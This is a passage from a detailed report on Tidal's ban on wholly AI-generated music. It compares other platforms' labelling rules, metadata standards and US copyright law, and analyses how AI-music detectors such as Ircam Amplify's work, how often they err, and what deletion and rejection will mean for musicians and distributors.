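Deezer's rules cover roughly the same class of music as Tidal's, and Deezer identifies the tracks with its own detector. It has tagged them since June 2025 and keeps them out of editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by August 2026. It also announces a setting, due before the end of the year, that will remove these tracks from a user's search results.

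Deezer has also begun to delete some AI music. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published in July, the company said it would take down AI-generated tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months. If listeners play Deezer's AI tracks as rarely as Tidal's, the six-month rule could remove most of them. A generated song with a few real listeners can stay on Deezer but not on Tidal.

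Spotify does not ban AI music, and The Fader reported that it does not demote tracks for using AI. Its strongest measure concerns the artist's public identity. Since mid-September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on some profiles whose name and imagery appear to represent a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. Artists can declare this themselves, or Spotify's reviewers can apply the badge, subject to appeal. Spotify leaves these artists out of its recommendations by default. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) gives The Velvet Sundown, with its generated photographs of imaginary musicians, as an example of the problem.

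Spotify's test and Tidal's can give opposite results. A man who types prompts into Suno and releases the songs under his own name and photograph needs no persona badge on Spotify, but Tidal bans his recordings. A woman who writes, sings and plays everything herself but appears as an invented, photorealistic AI character could get the badge and lose recommendations on Spotify, while Tidal allows her recordings.

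Spotify does delete tracks in bulk, but for a different reason. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reported that Spotify had removed over 75 million spam tracks. Giella calls these AI tracks, but "spam" is probably more accurate, because The Fader describes a filter for mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, all of which people can make without AI.

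### Apple's tags and the industry's two labels

Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to declare AI use. It introduced its "Transparency Tags" on 4 March 2026, and Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reported that suppliers could use them immediately and would later have to use them on new deliveries. According to the definitions 9to5Mac quoted from Apple's email to its partners, a supplier applies the Track tag when AI generated "a material portion" of a recording, and the Composition tag when it generated a material portion of the lyrics or another part of the song. Separate tags cover artwork and music videos.

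Apple tags AI use in recordings and compositions separately, a distinction Tidal's AI badge cannot show. Apple's service allows both a band's recording of a song written by a chatbot, which gets only the Composition tag, and a songwriter's demo re-rendered by Suno, which gets only the Track tag.

In July 2026 eight music organisations, including the record industry bodies IFPI and RIAA, proposed a simpler, voluntary system with two labels. ARIA (2026), the Australian recording industry's association, welcomed it on 10 July. WIN's *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* defines a recording as "AI-Generated" if AI made all or the primary portion of its creative elements. An AI lead vocal or one key AI instrumental performance is enough. A recording is "AI-Assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments but generative AI supplied some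 other expressive element. For now, the labels do not cover lyrics or composition.

The table applies these rules to five kinds of track. Most of the Bandcamp verdicts are inferences from its short announcement.

| Track | Tidal | Bandcamp | Subvert | Apple's tags | Industry label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only song | Banned | Barred | Barred | Track and Composition | AI-Generated |
| Human demo re-rendered by AI | Banned if only audio parts count | Probably barred | Barred | Track | AI-Generated |
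| Human voice over a generated backing | Allowed | Probably barred | Barred | Track | AI-Generated |
| AI singer with four human musicians | Allowed | Unclear | Barred unless the voice meets its consent rule | Track | AI-Generated |
| AI-written song performed by people | Allowed | Unclear | Barred | Composition | None |

Tidal is the most permissive of the three platforms with bans in the table. Its terms also differ from the industry's. A track with a human voice over a generated backing counts as AI-assisted on Tidal but would carry the industry's "AI-Generated" label. A musician who relied on that label would expect Tidal to delete far more music than it has said it will.

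### Describing AI use part by part

DDEX's standard for track metadata already offers a more detailed alternative. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, senders using version 4.3.1 or later can state that a recording, or each contribution to it, was made fully or partly by a generative AI tool.

The *XML reference*, a technical guide from the distribution company LabelGrid, describes how the sender marks each contribution None, Partly or All for AI use. If AI produced a contribution entirely, the entry "GenerativeAI" replaces a person's name. For a song with human lyrics that Suno set to music and performed, the sender would name the lyricist with the value None, then enter GenerativeAI as composer, vocalist and instrumentalist. For a prompt-only song, the sender would also enter GenerativeAI as lyricist. The standard can therefore distinguish these two songs,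 unlike the three categories Interspace Music listed.

Spotify shows listeners part of this information as AI credits, for roles such as lyrics, vocals and production. In a 2025 statement quoted by Sound Credit, Spotify called AI use "a spectrum, not a binary" and argued that the industry should not have to classify every song as either AI or not AI. The credits are optional, so an uploader can hide the use of Suno by leaving them out. Only some distributors support the credits, and Spotify warns on its help page *AI Credits* that a song without them may still have involved AI.

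Some evidence suggests that listeners want this kind of detail. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Their attitudes also depended on the task. While 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use it to create a full track with little human involvement. Deezer, which commissioned the survey, sells AI detection technology and so has an interest in labelling. Still, Tidal's badge gave listeners no information about AI-assisted music, and the ban won't either.

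The DDEX value Partly covers a wide range of AI use. LabelGrid converts both "minor AI assistance only" and "AI generated material portions" to Partly, so a recording with one generated cymbal can carry the same value as a recording in which only the guitar part is human.

The value for the whole track is a bigger problem for Tidal. LabelGrid asks separately about the recording and the composition, then uses the higher answer. Sound Credit, which makes software for recording credits, chooses All only if every listed contributor is AI. The two methods give different answers in some hard cases.

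| Track | LabelGrid's value | Sound Credit's value | Tidal's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only song | All | All | Banned |
| Human lyrics sung by Suno | All | Partly | Banned if only audio parts count |
| AI-written song performed by people | All | Partly | Allowed |

If Tidal rejects every delivery marked All at track level, it will reject LabelGrid's version of the last song, even though people sang and played every note. It could avoid this by checking the entries for individual performers. Sound Credit's method has the opposite weakness, because crediting one human lyricist changes All to Partly.

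### Human authorship in US copyright law

US copyright law also considers human and AI contributions separately. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that prompts alone do not make someone the author of what a generative system produces. With the tools then available, users could describe the result they wanted but could not control how the system expressed it. The Office said that rewriting a prompt many times did not change this, and compared doing so to rolling dice again and choosing from more results.

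The Office identified two ways a person can still have protection. If people put their own expression into a system and it remains perceptible in the output, they keep copyright in that expression. In the report's example, an artist fed a drawing into an image generator and registered the parts of it that were still visible in the result. People can also protect the creative way they select, arrange or modify generated material, though the generated material itself stays unprotected.

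An artist who uses AI as a tool does not lose copyright in the rest of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed to a recording it had registered by the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. The recording used an AI model to recreate his voice.

Later rulings have confirmed the need for a human author but have not established how much a person must contribute. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register an image because Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as its sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Since no human was listed, the appeals court did not have to decide how much human involvement would be enough. In February 2026, CMS looked at several jurisdictions and described that question as far from settled.

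Copyright law and Tidal's policy can treat the re-rendered demo differently. The songwriter still owns the copyright in the composition, because her words and tune are audible in Suno's version, and a stranger who wanted to release a cover would need a licence. She probably has no copyright in the new sound recording, since Suno generated the voice and instruments and none of her own performance remains. If Tidal counts only audio parts, it will delete the track even though she owns the song.

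The reverse happens when someone adds a single triangle note to a prompt-only song. Tidal's definition allows the song under either reading. But the note is almost certainly too slight for copyright protection, and a machine made everything else, so other people could freely copy nearly the entire track.

These results differ partly because the Copyright Office can protect one part of a work and leave the rest unprotected, whereas Tidal has to keep or delete the whole recording. The Office also asks applicants to identify and exclude any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and it judges each work individually. A record assembled from a hundred generated fragments could receive protection for its arrangement once the applicant explained the work involved. Tidal would probably ban the same record, and a detector would analyze only the finished audio, without that explanation.

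## How Tidal identifies AI-generated recordings, and how often it may err

Tidal decides whether a recording is wholly AI-generated by checking the metadata that arrives with it and analyzing its audio. On its August help page, Tidal also asked listeners to report untagged tracks that they believed were entirely AI-generated.

Metadata can record facts that are not audible, such as who wrote the lyrics, but it depends on the uploader's honesty. The ban will give uploaders a stronger reason not to declare AI use than the loss of royalties did. Boles expects distributors to choose between tagging their deliveries honestly and leaving detection to Tidal. When an uploader lies, Tidal has to rely almost entirely on the audio.

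### Ircam Amplify's detector

The detector comes from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French institute for research on music and sound. The company released the first version in 2024, and Music Business Worldwide's *Ircam Amplify unveils AI tool to detect AI-generated music* reported a claimed accuracy of 98.5%. Music In Africa's *Ircam Amplify launches AI music detection tool* reports that the company trained a neural network on human-made music and publicly available AI-generated music, and that the tool can name the generator behind a track. Tidal probably uses this feature to attribute 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno.

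The institute, IRCAM, says the current version analyses only the audio, not metadata, and gives each track a probability of being AI-generated. It can process more than 250,000 tracks an hour. At that speed, scanning Tidal's nearly 430 million tracks would take about 72 days, so Tidal had time to scan them all between July and the announcement of the ban.

Houghton reported that Ircam Amplify claims to detect all major and emerging generators, including Suno, Udio, Sonauto and ElevenLabs. The company puts its accuracy at 99% and its false positive rate below 0.02%, which would mean at most one wrong flag for every 5,000 recordings that are not wholly AI-generated. IRCAM's page gives the same accuracy but a false positive rate of "less than 1%". Both can be true, but the second claim allows fifty times as many errors. The two figures may come from different versions, thresholds or test sets.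 Ircam Amplify does not appear to have published the test set behind either figure, and Boles notes that the 0.02% is a vendor's claim that has not been audited.

The 99% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without details of the test set, because it combines false positives with missed AI tracks. Suppose half the test tracks were human and half were AI-generated. With a false positive rate of 0.02%, the detector would have to miss about 2% of the AI tracks for its overall accuracy to be 99%. If it missed the same share on Tidal, about 550,000 wholly AI-generated tracks would remain untagged in the catalogue.

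Tidal has not said how high a track must score on the detector before Tidal tags or deletes it, whether a person checks the result, or whether the software analyses whole tracks or excerpts. Nathalie Birocheau, Ircam Amplify's chief executive, said in a statement Houghton quoted that the industry needs a partner who is "clear about where the evidence is inconclusive". Tidal has not explained what it does with tracks when the detector's results are inconclusive.

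Another vendor, ACRCloud, publishes more about its detector. Its documentation page, *ai music detection*, gives a threshold of 50%, so a track that scores 51% counts as AI-generated. ACRCloud reports that, on its own test data, the detector wrongly flagged 0.08% of human tracks and missed 0.12% of AI ones. The page also gives separate results for each generator, so customers can see where the detector is weaker. It correctly identified 99.70% of tracks from Suno but only 97.70% of those from Sonauto, now called Treblo.

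### From audio to a score

Ircam Amplify has not published its detector's design. Many published detectors follow the same steps, and BMAT (2026), a music technology company, describes one that classifies five-second clips:

1. Software cuts the audio into very short slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. A held flute note appears in it as a few horizontal lines.
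2. A neural network looks for small patterns in the picture and combines them into larger ones. Its developers have trained it on many recordings labelled as human or AI-generated.
3. The network produces a score, usually between 0 and 1.
4. The user of the detector compares the score with a threshold and treats anything above it as AI-generated.

The score measures how strongly the audio resembles the AI-generated examples in the training data, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that AI made 70% of the track. A short generated passage could raise the score as much as a long one, depending on how the detector combines its results.

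The patterns can be inaudible. Many generators first produce a compressed version of the music, with far fewer values per second than an audio file needs. A component called a decoder then expands that version into finished sound, leaving traces in it.

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Afchar and colleagues at Deezer analysed deconvolution, a type of layer that many decoders use for this step. To turn 12,000 values per second into 48,000, for example, the layer puts three zeros after each value, then smooths the result with a filter. Adding zeros at regular intervals repeats the signal's spectrum, so anything at 0 Hz appears again at 12,000 Hz and 24,000 Hz. In general, if the layer multiplies the number of values by *k* and outputs *F* values per second, the copies are *F*/*k* Hz apart. The filter weakens them but tends to leave small peaks at evenly spaced frequencies.

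*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of AI music detectors, demonstrated the effect with the sound of a single click. A click contains all frequencies equally, so its spectrum is flat. After the click passed through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs audio, its spectrum had regular ripples. A real piano or voice rarely produces anything so evenly spaced.

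The position of the peaks depends on the decoder's design rather than on the music it was trained on, so Afchar and colleagues could build a detector that looks for the peaks directly with a simple statistical model. The model has about 4,000 adjustable values, compared with 88 million in the largest detector that Liu and colleagues tested. In Afchar and colleagues' main test, it identified 97.2% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 2.0% of human ones. They report that Deezer uses this method in its own detector.

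Larger networks can do better under good conditions. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin showed that even basic ones easily exceeded 99% accuracy, but warned that such detectors may fail on altered audio and on music from generators missing from their training data.

### An outside test of Tidal's supplier

Liu and colleagues appear to have published the only outside test that names Ircam Amplify. They sent the company's detector a ten-second excerpt from each of 1,990 human recordings and 4,500 AI-generated ones, and counted any excerpt that scored above 0.5 as AI-generated. The test also included a separate set of 200 human pieces that the researchers had remixed with AI.

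| Tracks | Number tested | Errors by Ircam Amplify's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,990 | 9.0% flagged as AI |
| All AI-generated | 4,500 | 28.9% missed |
| Suno | 250 | None missed |
| Udio | 250 | 30.4% missed |
| Google's Lyria RealTime | 500 | 79.2% missed |
| Human pieces remixed by AI | 200 | 39.6% classed as human |

A false positive rate of 9% is 450 times the company's claimed maximum. But the test probably overstates the problem for Tidal. The researchers chose the threshold, and Tidal may require a much higher score. Ten seconds is also a short sample. When the researchers gave other detectors 30 seconds, most made fewer mistakes, and the false positive rate of Deezer's method fell from 2.0% to 0.66%. Ircam Amplify may also have improved its detector since the test.

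Tidal's own count shows that its detector does not perform this badly in practice. If Tidal has scanned its whole catalogue, it has flagged 6.3% of it, so the false positive rate would be only 6.3% even if every flag were wrong. Much of the flagged music presumably comes from Suno, so the real rate must be well below that. But we can't tell from this whether the rate is closer to 1% or to 0.02%.

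The perfect score for Suno is good news for Tidal, since most of the tracks it tags come from Suno. But the tested tracks came from versions 2 to 3.5, which are now old, so the score may not hold for current versions.

Suno's 94% share may mean that it dominates the uploads, but the weak results for Udio and Lyria suggest that the detector may instead find Suno tracks more easily. Tidal has tagged about 1.6 million tracks from other sources. Under the pessimistic assumption that the detector missed 79.2% of such tracks, as it did with Lyria RealTime, the catalogue would contain nearly 8 million of them, and Suno's true share would be about three quarters.

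### Generators and human music the detector has not seen

A detector can fail when a new generator leaves different traces. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing one generator at a time from the training data of nine detectors, then testing the detectors on that generator's music. Deezer's method missed 1.7% of Suno tracks, 61.3% of Udio tracks and 97.3% of Lyria RealTime tracks. The best neural network missed less than 1% of tracks from each generator, so a good detector can sometimes recognise music from a generator that was not in its training data.

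AI-music detectors can miss tracks from generators that weren't in their training data, and from new versions of generators that were. Bordovský, an independent researcher, trained a detector on about 13,500 tracks, including music from twelve generators. It was about 96% accurate on new tracks from those generators, but it classed music from Lyria, which was not among them, as "100% human". It also failed on Suno v4, although its training data included earlier and later versions. If Ircam Amplify's detector has similar gaps, Tidal could miss many tracks after each Suno update until the detector is retrained.

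*MusicDET* (Han, Wang and Gui, 2026) tries to avoid this dependence by training a detector only on real music. The detector estimates how typical a recording is of that music and flags recordings that seem too unlikely. On two standard collections of test tracks, it outperformed conventional detectors, especially on music from generators those detectors had not been trained on. However, it may also flag unusual human music. It might be more likely to misclassify an album of prepared piano or circuit-bent toys than an ordinary pop song from Suno.

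Conventional detectors also misclassify unfamiliar human music, a problem that matters more to musicians. Liu and colleagues tested the nine detectors they had trained on 8,672 human recordings from the Free Music Archive, all uploaded before 2010. A network that had made almost no mistakes in the main test wrongly flagged 71.6% of them as AI-generated. The best neural network wrongly flagged about 20%, and Deezer's simpler method 5.6%.

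None of those recordings could have come from Suno, which did not exist until more than a decade later. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the particular human recordings in the benchmark, perhaps by their sound quality or file format, rather than human music in general. Liu and colleagues did not run this test on Ircam Amplify's detector, and a commercial product was probably trained on a broader range of music. Still, the results show why a low false positive rate on a company's own test set is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a catalogue of hundreds of millions of tracks, including home demos, digitised cassettes and field recordings.

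Tidal could reduce this risk by checking release dates. A recording that a label released in 1985 cannot be wholly AI-generated in the modern sense, whatever its score. An uploader can enter a false date, but the label's records or an old copy of the record would confirm the real one. Tidal has not said whether it does this.

### Altered audio and AI-assisted recordings

Changes to a track between the generator and the streaming service can also weaken or move the traces in it. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors are nearly perfect on unaltered AI tracks but perform far worse after simple changes to the audio. The paper proposes a detector that can still recognise the pattern of peaks when processing has shifted it.

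Commercial products have the same weakness. Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues assembled 30,000 full tracks, two thirds of them from Suno and Udio users, for *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025). They found that one basic change to the audio easily fooled a commercial detector. When Liu and colleagues altered AI-generated tracks in eight ways, Ircam Amplify's detector missed 26% to 79% of them, depending on the change. Some of these changes are a normal part of preparing music for release, so an uploader could unintentionally make a track harder to detect.

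Processing may also cause the opposite error, because a detector trained only on clean human recordings and AI-generated ones may learn to treat signs of heavy editing as signs of AI. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) addresses this by including edited and processed music among its non-AI examples. The detector then has to separate AI-generated variants of songs from edited variants of related songs, which is closer to the decision a streaming service faces.

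AI-assisted music is harder to classify because it can contain real traces of a neural network. Bordovský took music that a person had written and performed and passed it through a neural codec, which compresses audio and rebuilds it with a decoder. A detector flagged the result as AI-generated. It had correctly found traces of the decoder, but such traces don't show who made the music.

AI tools that restore old tapes, separate a mix into parts or change the sound of a voice may leave similar traces, though they don't all rebuild audio in the same way and some may leave nothing a detector can recognise. Tidal allows recordings made with these tools, so flagging one as wholly AI-generated would be an error. If Ircam Amplify measured its 0.02% on human music made without AI, the figure is a poor guide to how often such errors occur.

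The remixed tracks that Liu and colleagues tested don't fill this gap. The researchers fed human pieces into a text-to-music generator along with instructions based on musicians' advice, and the generator produced new 30-second versions, so all the final audio came from AI, as with the songwriter's demo that Suno re-renders. The detector flagged 60.4% of these tracks. Those flags were correct if Tidal counts only audio parts, because the tracks are then wholly AI-generated, but wrong if lyrics and melody count too.

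Nobody appears to have published results for Ircam Amplify's tool on the mixtures that Tidal's definition clearly protects, such as a human singer over a generated backing. Cyanite, a competitor, says Ircam Amplify's tool can flag AI-generated sections within a track. This could help with a song that has a generated introduction followed by a human performance. It would help less when a person plays guitar over a generated band throughout, because every section would contain both human and generated music.

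### Checking the detector by ear

A human reviewer could not reliably correct the detector's mistakes just by listening. In an earlier survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of participants could not recognise wholly AI-generated tracks, a figure CMS cited against Bandcamp's manual review. An experienced sound engineer might do better than the public, but the survey gives little reason to trust an ordinary listener's impression over a detector's score.

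People also seem unaware of how much AI-generated music they listen to. Wendel reports that 74% of streaming users in the 2026 Deezer and Ipsos survey thought they had no wholly AI-generated tracks in their playlists. Deezer's internal data suggested that 57% of people did have some. The comparison depends on Deezer's detector being right, and the data presumably cover only its own users, but the gap is too wide for modest errors to close.

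A reviewer would therefore need evidence from outside the finished track, such as the musician's project files, early demos or a video of the recording session. Usually only the musician can supply these.

### How many recordings Tidal may wrongly flag

Even a very low false positive rate would produce many errors in a catalogue as large as Tidal's. About 402 million of its roughly 429 million tracks have no tag. If we assume for simplicity that these are exactly the recordings that are not wholly AI-generated, the detector would wrongly flag about 80,000 of them at a false positive rate of 0.02%, and about 4 million at 1%.

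The same method works for new music. Andersen expects 80,000 to 85,000 rejections a day. If those are 43% of deliveries, another 106,000 to 113,000 tracks arrive each day that are not wholly AI-generated. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the detector would wrongly flag 21 to 23 of them a day, or about 8,000 a year. The table also includes ACRCloud's published rate, which falls between Ircam Amplify's two claims.

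| False positive rate | Wrong flags in the catalogue | Share of the 27 million tagged tracks | Wrong flags among new deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Ircam Amplify's claimed maximum) | About 80,000 | 0.3% | 21 to 23 a day |
| 0.08% (ACRCloud's own test) | About 320,000 | 1.2% | 85 to 90 a day |
| 1% (the limit on IRCAM's page) | About 4 million | 15% | 1,060 to 1,130 a day |

A flag on an old track is less reliable than one on a new delivery, even if the false positive rate is the same, because AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of the catalogue than of current deliveries. The catalogue has about 15 human-made tracks for each AI-generated track the detector correctly flags, while new deliveries have only one or two. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, about one in 340 flags in the catalogue would be wrong, compared with about one in 3,800 among new deliveries.

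These estimates assume that Tidal scanned its whole catalogue, uses a threshold at which the claimed rate applies, and takes no other step that would catch mistakes. The detector is fast enough to scan the whole catalogue, but Tidal has not confirmed that it did so. If it scanned only half, there would be about half as many wrong flags. The 402 million tracks also include wholly AI-generated ones that the detector missed, but these change the result very little unless there are tens of millions of them.

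The estimates also assume that the rate is the same for every kind of music, which is almost certainly false. Suppose 1% of the untagged recordings, about 4 million, are AI-assisted in ways that leave a decoder's traces. If the detector flagged one in ten of those, it would make 400,000 errors, five times as many as the 80,000 in the table. The 1% and the one in ten are invented, since Tidal has published nothing from which to estimate them, but the example shows how a small group of difficult recordings could produce most of the mistakes.

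Such errors would also tend to affect the same musicians repeatedly. A musician who runs every vocal through the same AI restoration tool may have a whole album flagged. The same recording can also appear on a single, an album and a compilation, and the detector will probably wrongly flag it each time. The 80,000 wrong flags would therefore involve fewer than 80,000 recordings and even fewer musicians.

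Most of the wrongly flagged tracks might have few listeners, since most music on streaming services has few. Tidal's finding that 96% of tagged tracks had no plays in three months doesn't show whether this is so, because wrong flags could be a small share of all tagged tracks and still be common among the million or so that people did play. At an error rate of 0.02%, if listeners had played half of the 80,000 wrongly flagged recordings, those would be almost 4% of the tagged tracks with any plays. Tidal could check a sample of the tagged tracks that people played and publish the result without revealing how its detector works.

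### What the audio cannot show

Tidal's definition depends on how people made a recording, but its detector analyzes only the finished audio, which does not reveal every step of that process. A songwriter and a chatbot can write the same lyric, for example, and Suno will generate vocals from it in the same way. The audio also cannot show whether someone spent a week choosing and arranging generated fragments or accepted the first result.

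Metadata could supply some of this information, and Tidal could compare the credits with the detector's result. But an uploader can credit a guitarist who doesn't exist or omit the use of Suno. Birocheau suggests that distributors and labels use the same detector before they deliver a track. This would catch many AI-generated tracks earlier, but it would not be an independent check, because the same software would usually repeat its errors.

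Detectors have the most difficulty showing that a recording is "wholly" AI-generated. Finding the right traces is enough to show that it contains some AI-generated sound, but under the test that 404 Media reported, a detector would also have to rule out any human part. A real tambourine added to a Suno track would count as a human part, but it barely changes the audio. A detector that has learned only to recognise a decoder's traces will probably flag the track with or without the tambourine.

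Tidal can make such errors less likely by requiring a very high score. Suppose a woman sings over a backing that Suno generated, and her track scores 0.8. If the threshold is 0.5, Tidal deletes a recording that its definition allows. If the threshold is 0.95, her track stays, but so does any song made entirely from a prompt that scores 0.9 because its uploader processed the audio. In practice, unless a track's metadata declares it to be AI-generated, the threshold determines whether Tidal treats it as fully AI-generated, and Tidal has not published the threshold.

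## Removal, rejected uploads and appeals from 9 December

Since July, a recording that Tidal judged wholly AI-generated has lost its royalties and gained a badge. From 9 December it will lose its place on the service as well. What happens to a track depends on whether Tidal already has it and on what its distributor has declared. Three invented songs show how the process should work:

- "Mill Town" is a Suno ballad that has been on Tidal since the spring and has had the AI tag since July.
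- "Neon Harbour" is a new Suno track, and its distributor declares in the metadata that it came solely from AI tools.
- "Salt Road" is a new track that arrives without any such statement, but Tidal's detector flags it.

### Deleting the tagged tracks

Tidal has already classified "Mill Town" and only has to delete it. According to Giella, Andersen said AI music would be completely gone by the new year. To remove 29 million tracks between 9 and 31 December, Tidal would have to delete about 1.26 million a day. Checking each track for one minute would take more than 2,600 people working eight hours every day. Tidal will therefore have to delete most tracks based on tags its software has already applied, including any mistaken tags.

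Reports of the announcement do not mention any warning to uploaders or the order in which Tidal will delete the tracks. The order could matter to musicians whose tracks were tagged by mistake. Only about 1.1 million of the tagged tracks had been played in the previous three months, and Tidal could delete those last to allow more time for complaints.

After the deletion, someone who saved "Mill Town" to a playlist may find a gap or a title that won't play. Tidal already greys out AI-labelled tracks for a while when listeners switch them off in the settings, and it might do the same with "Mill Town".

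### From 27 million tagged tracks to 29 million deletions

Deliveries between the announcement and 9 December should add 1.2 to 1.3 million tracks to the 27 million already tagged, and rounding could explain the rest of the gap to 29 million. If "roughly 27 million" meant 27.4 million, the total would be at least 28.6 million, which rounds to 29 million.

Tidal may also have counted the tagged tracks some time before publishing the number. At 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day, 2 million arrive in 24 or 25 days, so a mid-November count would explain the whole gap without any rounding.

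This explanation is an inference. It also depends on AI-generated tracks already arriving at the rate Andersen forecasts for future rejections. That seems reasonable, because Boles reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day in June.

Continued deliveries can explain the extra 2 million tracks, and nothing in the reports suggests that Tidal plans to lower the detector's threshold before it starts deleting. If it did, the extra tracks would have lower detection scores, and more of them would probably be wrongly flagged.

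### A new track that its distributor declares

Tidal plans to reject "Neon Harbour" because of its metadata. GeekRadar notes that this lets Tidal decide at delivery, before it has to analyse the audio. The rejection presumably goes to the distributor, which sent the track, so the musician will find out only if the distributor tells them.

The declaration can be wrong. For example, LabelGrid's method marks a band's recording of an AI-written song as entirely AI-generated, although Tidal allows such recordings. The distributor could correct the metadata and deliver the track again, but someone who generated the whole song could make the same change after a rejection. Tidal cannot tell an honest correction from a lie using the metadata alone, so it would have to rely on the detector.

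### A new track that the detector flags

Tidal plans to treat "Salt Road" the same way whether it is a Suno song whose uploader didn't disclose its origin or a human recording that the detector misclassified.

It is not entirely clear when Tidal will act. Houghton describes rejection based on metadata, "backed by audio detection technology", which suggests the detector will check tracks before they appear on the service. Stereogum writes that Tidal will "remove" the tracks its tools detect, so "Salt Road" might be available for a few hours or days first. Tidal has little technical reason to wait, since the detector could scan a full day's deliveries in under an hour at the speed IRCAM gives.

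Andersen's forecast also suggests that Tidal checks tracks on arrival. The 43% share of deliveries comes from Tidal's detector, and a forecast of 80,000 or more rejections a day makes sense only if Tidal also rejects tracks that nobody has declared.

Suppose the distributor of "Salt Road" states that AI made only part of the track and credits a singer by name, but the detector still gives it a very high score. Tidal's published rules don't specify whether the distributor's statement or the score takes precedence. That choice determines what happens to tracks with a human voice over a generated backing, which Tidal's definition allows. The reports also don't mention whether Tidal will give the musician a reason for a rejection or a score to dispute.

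A mistake at this stage is harder for a musician to notice than a mistaken tag. The musician behind "Mill Town" has had almost five months to see the badge and object. A musician who releases "Salt Road" on a Friday may first hear of the problem from a fan who can find the release on Spotify but not on Tidal.

### What distributors have to do

Tidal has quickly increased its demands on distributors. In June it said that it expected them to identify AI-generated music before delivery and that it "will begin to enforce" this, Music Business Worldwide reported. From 9 December, distributors must not deliver wholly AI-generated tracks, even if they identify them as AI-generated.

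No penalty for breaking this rule appears in the reports. Tidal could write one into its contracts, charge for rejected deliveries or stop working with a distributor that keeps sending them, but it has announced none of these measures. Without a penalty, a distributor that forwards thousands of Suno tracks will only have them rejected. It may already have collected its fee from the uploader, so it has little financial reason to check the tracks first.

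Andersen's forecast of 80,000 to 85,000 rejections a day implies that he expects many distributors to ignore the ban, since Tidal would have almost nothing to reject if they all obeyed it. The forecast is about what Tidal would get if distributors changed nothing. Boles suggests watching whether the 43% share falls after the deadline. A sharp fall would be a good sign that distributors had begun to filter, but it could also mean that uploaders had learned to disguise their tracks, because the share counts only what the detector finds.

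A cooperative distributor could withhold "Neon Harbour" from Tidal so that Tidal wouldn't have to reject it. The distributor would ask on its upload form whether AI made the whole recording. If the uploader answered yes, it would send the track only to the services that accept it.

Distributors were already responding to AI music and to Tidal's policy before the ban. RouteNote, writing about the June policy, told its artists that Tidal was "placing greater responsibility on distributors". MusicHub, another distributor, says on its help page that its policy is cautious because tools that generate complete recordings raise unresolved questions about copyright, ownership and the platforms' requirements. It applies this concern to "fully or predominantly" AI-generated recordings, a wider class than Tidal bans.

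A distributor that takes the wider view may reject music that Tidal would accept. If it refuses a singer's track because Suno made the backing, neither Tidal's definition nor its appeal form will help the singer, because Tidal never received the track. Houghton expects distributors to add strict, compulsory AI checks to their upload process. For many independent musicians, their distributor's rule may then matter more than Tidal's.

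### Why uploaders may stop declaring AI use

Until July, uploaders lost nothing by honestly declaring a wholly AI-generated track on Tidal. After that, the declaration put their royalties at risk. Interspace Music's *TIDAL Stopped Paying AI Music on July 15* told artists that a single disclosure field in the delivery "now decides" whether a release keeps its royalties. This overstated the field's importance, because Tidal's detector could also tag an undeclared track, but it made clear to uploaders that an honest answer might cost them royalties.

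From 9 December, an honest answer guarantees rejection. A dishonest one leads to rejection only if the detector catches the track. Let *V* be what a place on Tidal is worth to the uploader, *d* the chance that the detector catches an undeclared track, and *P* any extra penalty for hiding the use of AI. An uploader who declares gets nothing. One who stays silent can expect, on average:

(1 − *d*) × *V* − *d* × *P*

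If there is no penalty, an uploader who cares only about getting the track onto Tidal does better by staying silent, even if the detector rarely fails.

Honesty is the better choice for an uploader only if the penalty *P* is greater than *V* × (1 − *d*)/*d*. With a detector that catches 98% of AI tracks, a penalty worth about 2% of *V* would be enough. If the detector missed 28.9%, as Ircam Amplify's did in the test by Liu and colleagues, the penalty would have to be about 41% of *V*. If its detector works well, Tidal could therefore make honesty worthwhile with a fairly mild penalty, such as a short suspension for uploaders who repeatedly hide AI use. But it would also have to avoid punishing musicians whose human recordings the detector mistook for AI.

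Many uploaders won't calculate like this. Most tagged tracks have no plays, so a place on Tidal is worth almost nothing to their makers, and some people will answer honestly because they are asked. Uploaders whose tracks attract listeners or bot plays have the most reason to stay silent.

Uploaders can also declare that AI made the recording "Partly", which is easier than lying outright. The metadata standard allows this answer, and Tidal accepts it and can hardly disprove it. If many uploaders choose it, the label will become less informative for other services too, because distributors commonly send the same metadata everywhere. Tidal's small size limits this effect, since few people will change what they tell Spotify just to stay on Tidal.

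### Tidal Upload

Houghton reports that the ban also covers Tidal Upload, so Tidal will delete wholly AI-generated uploads there and refuse new ones.

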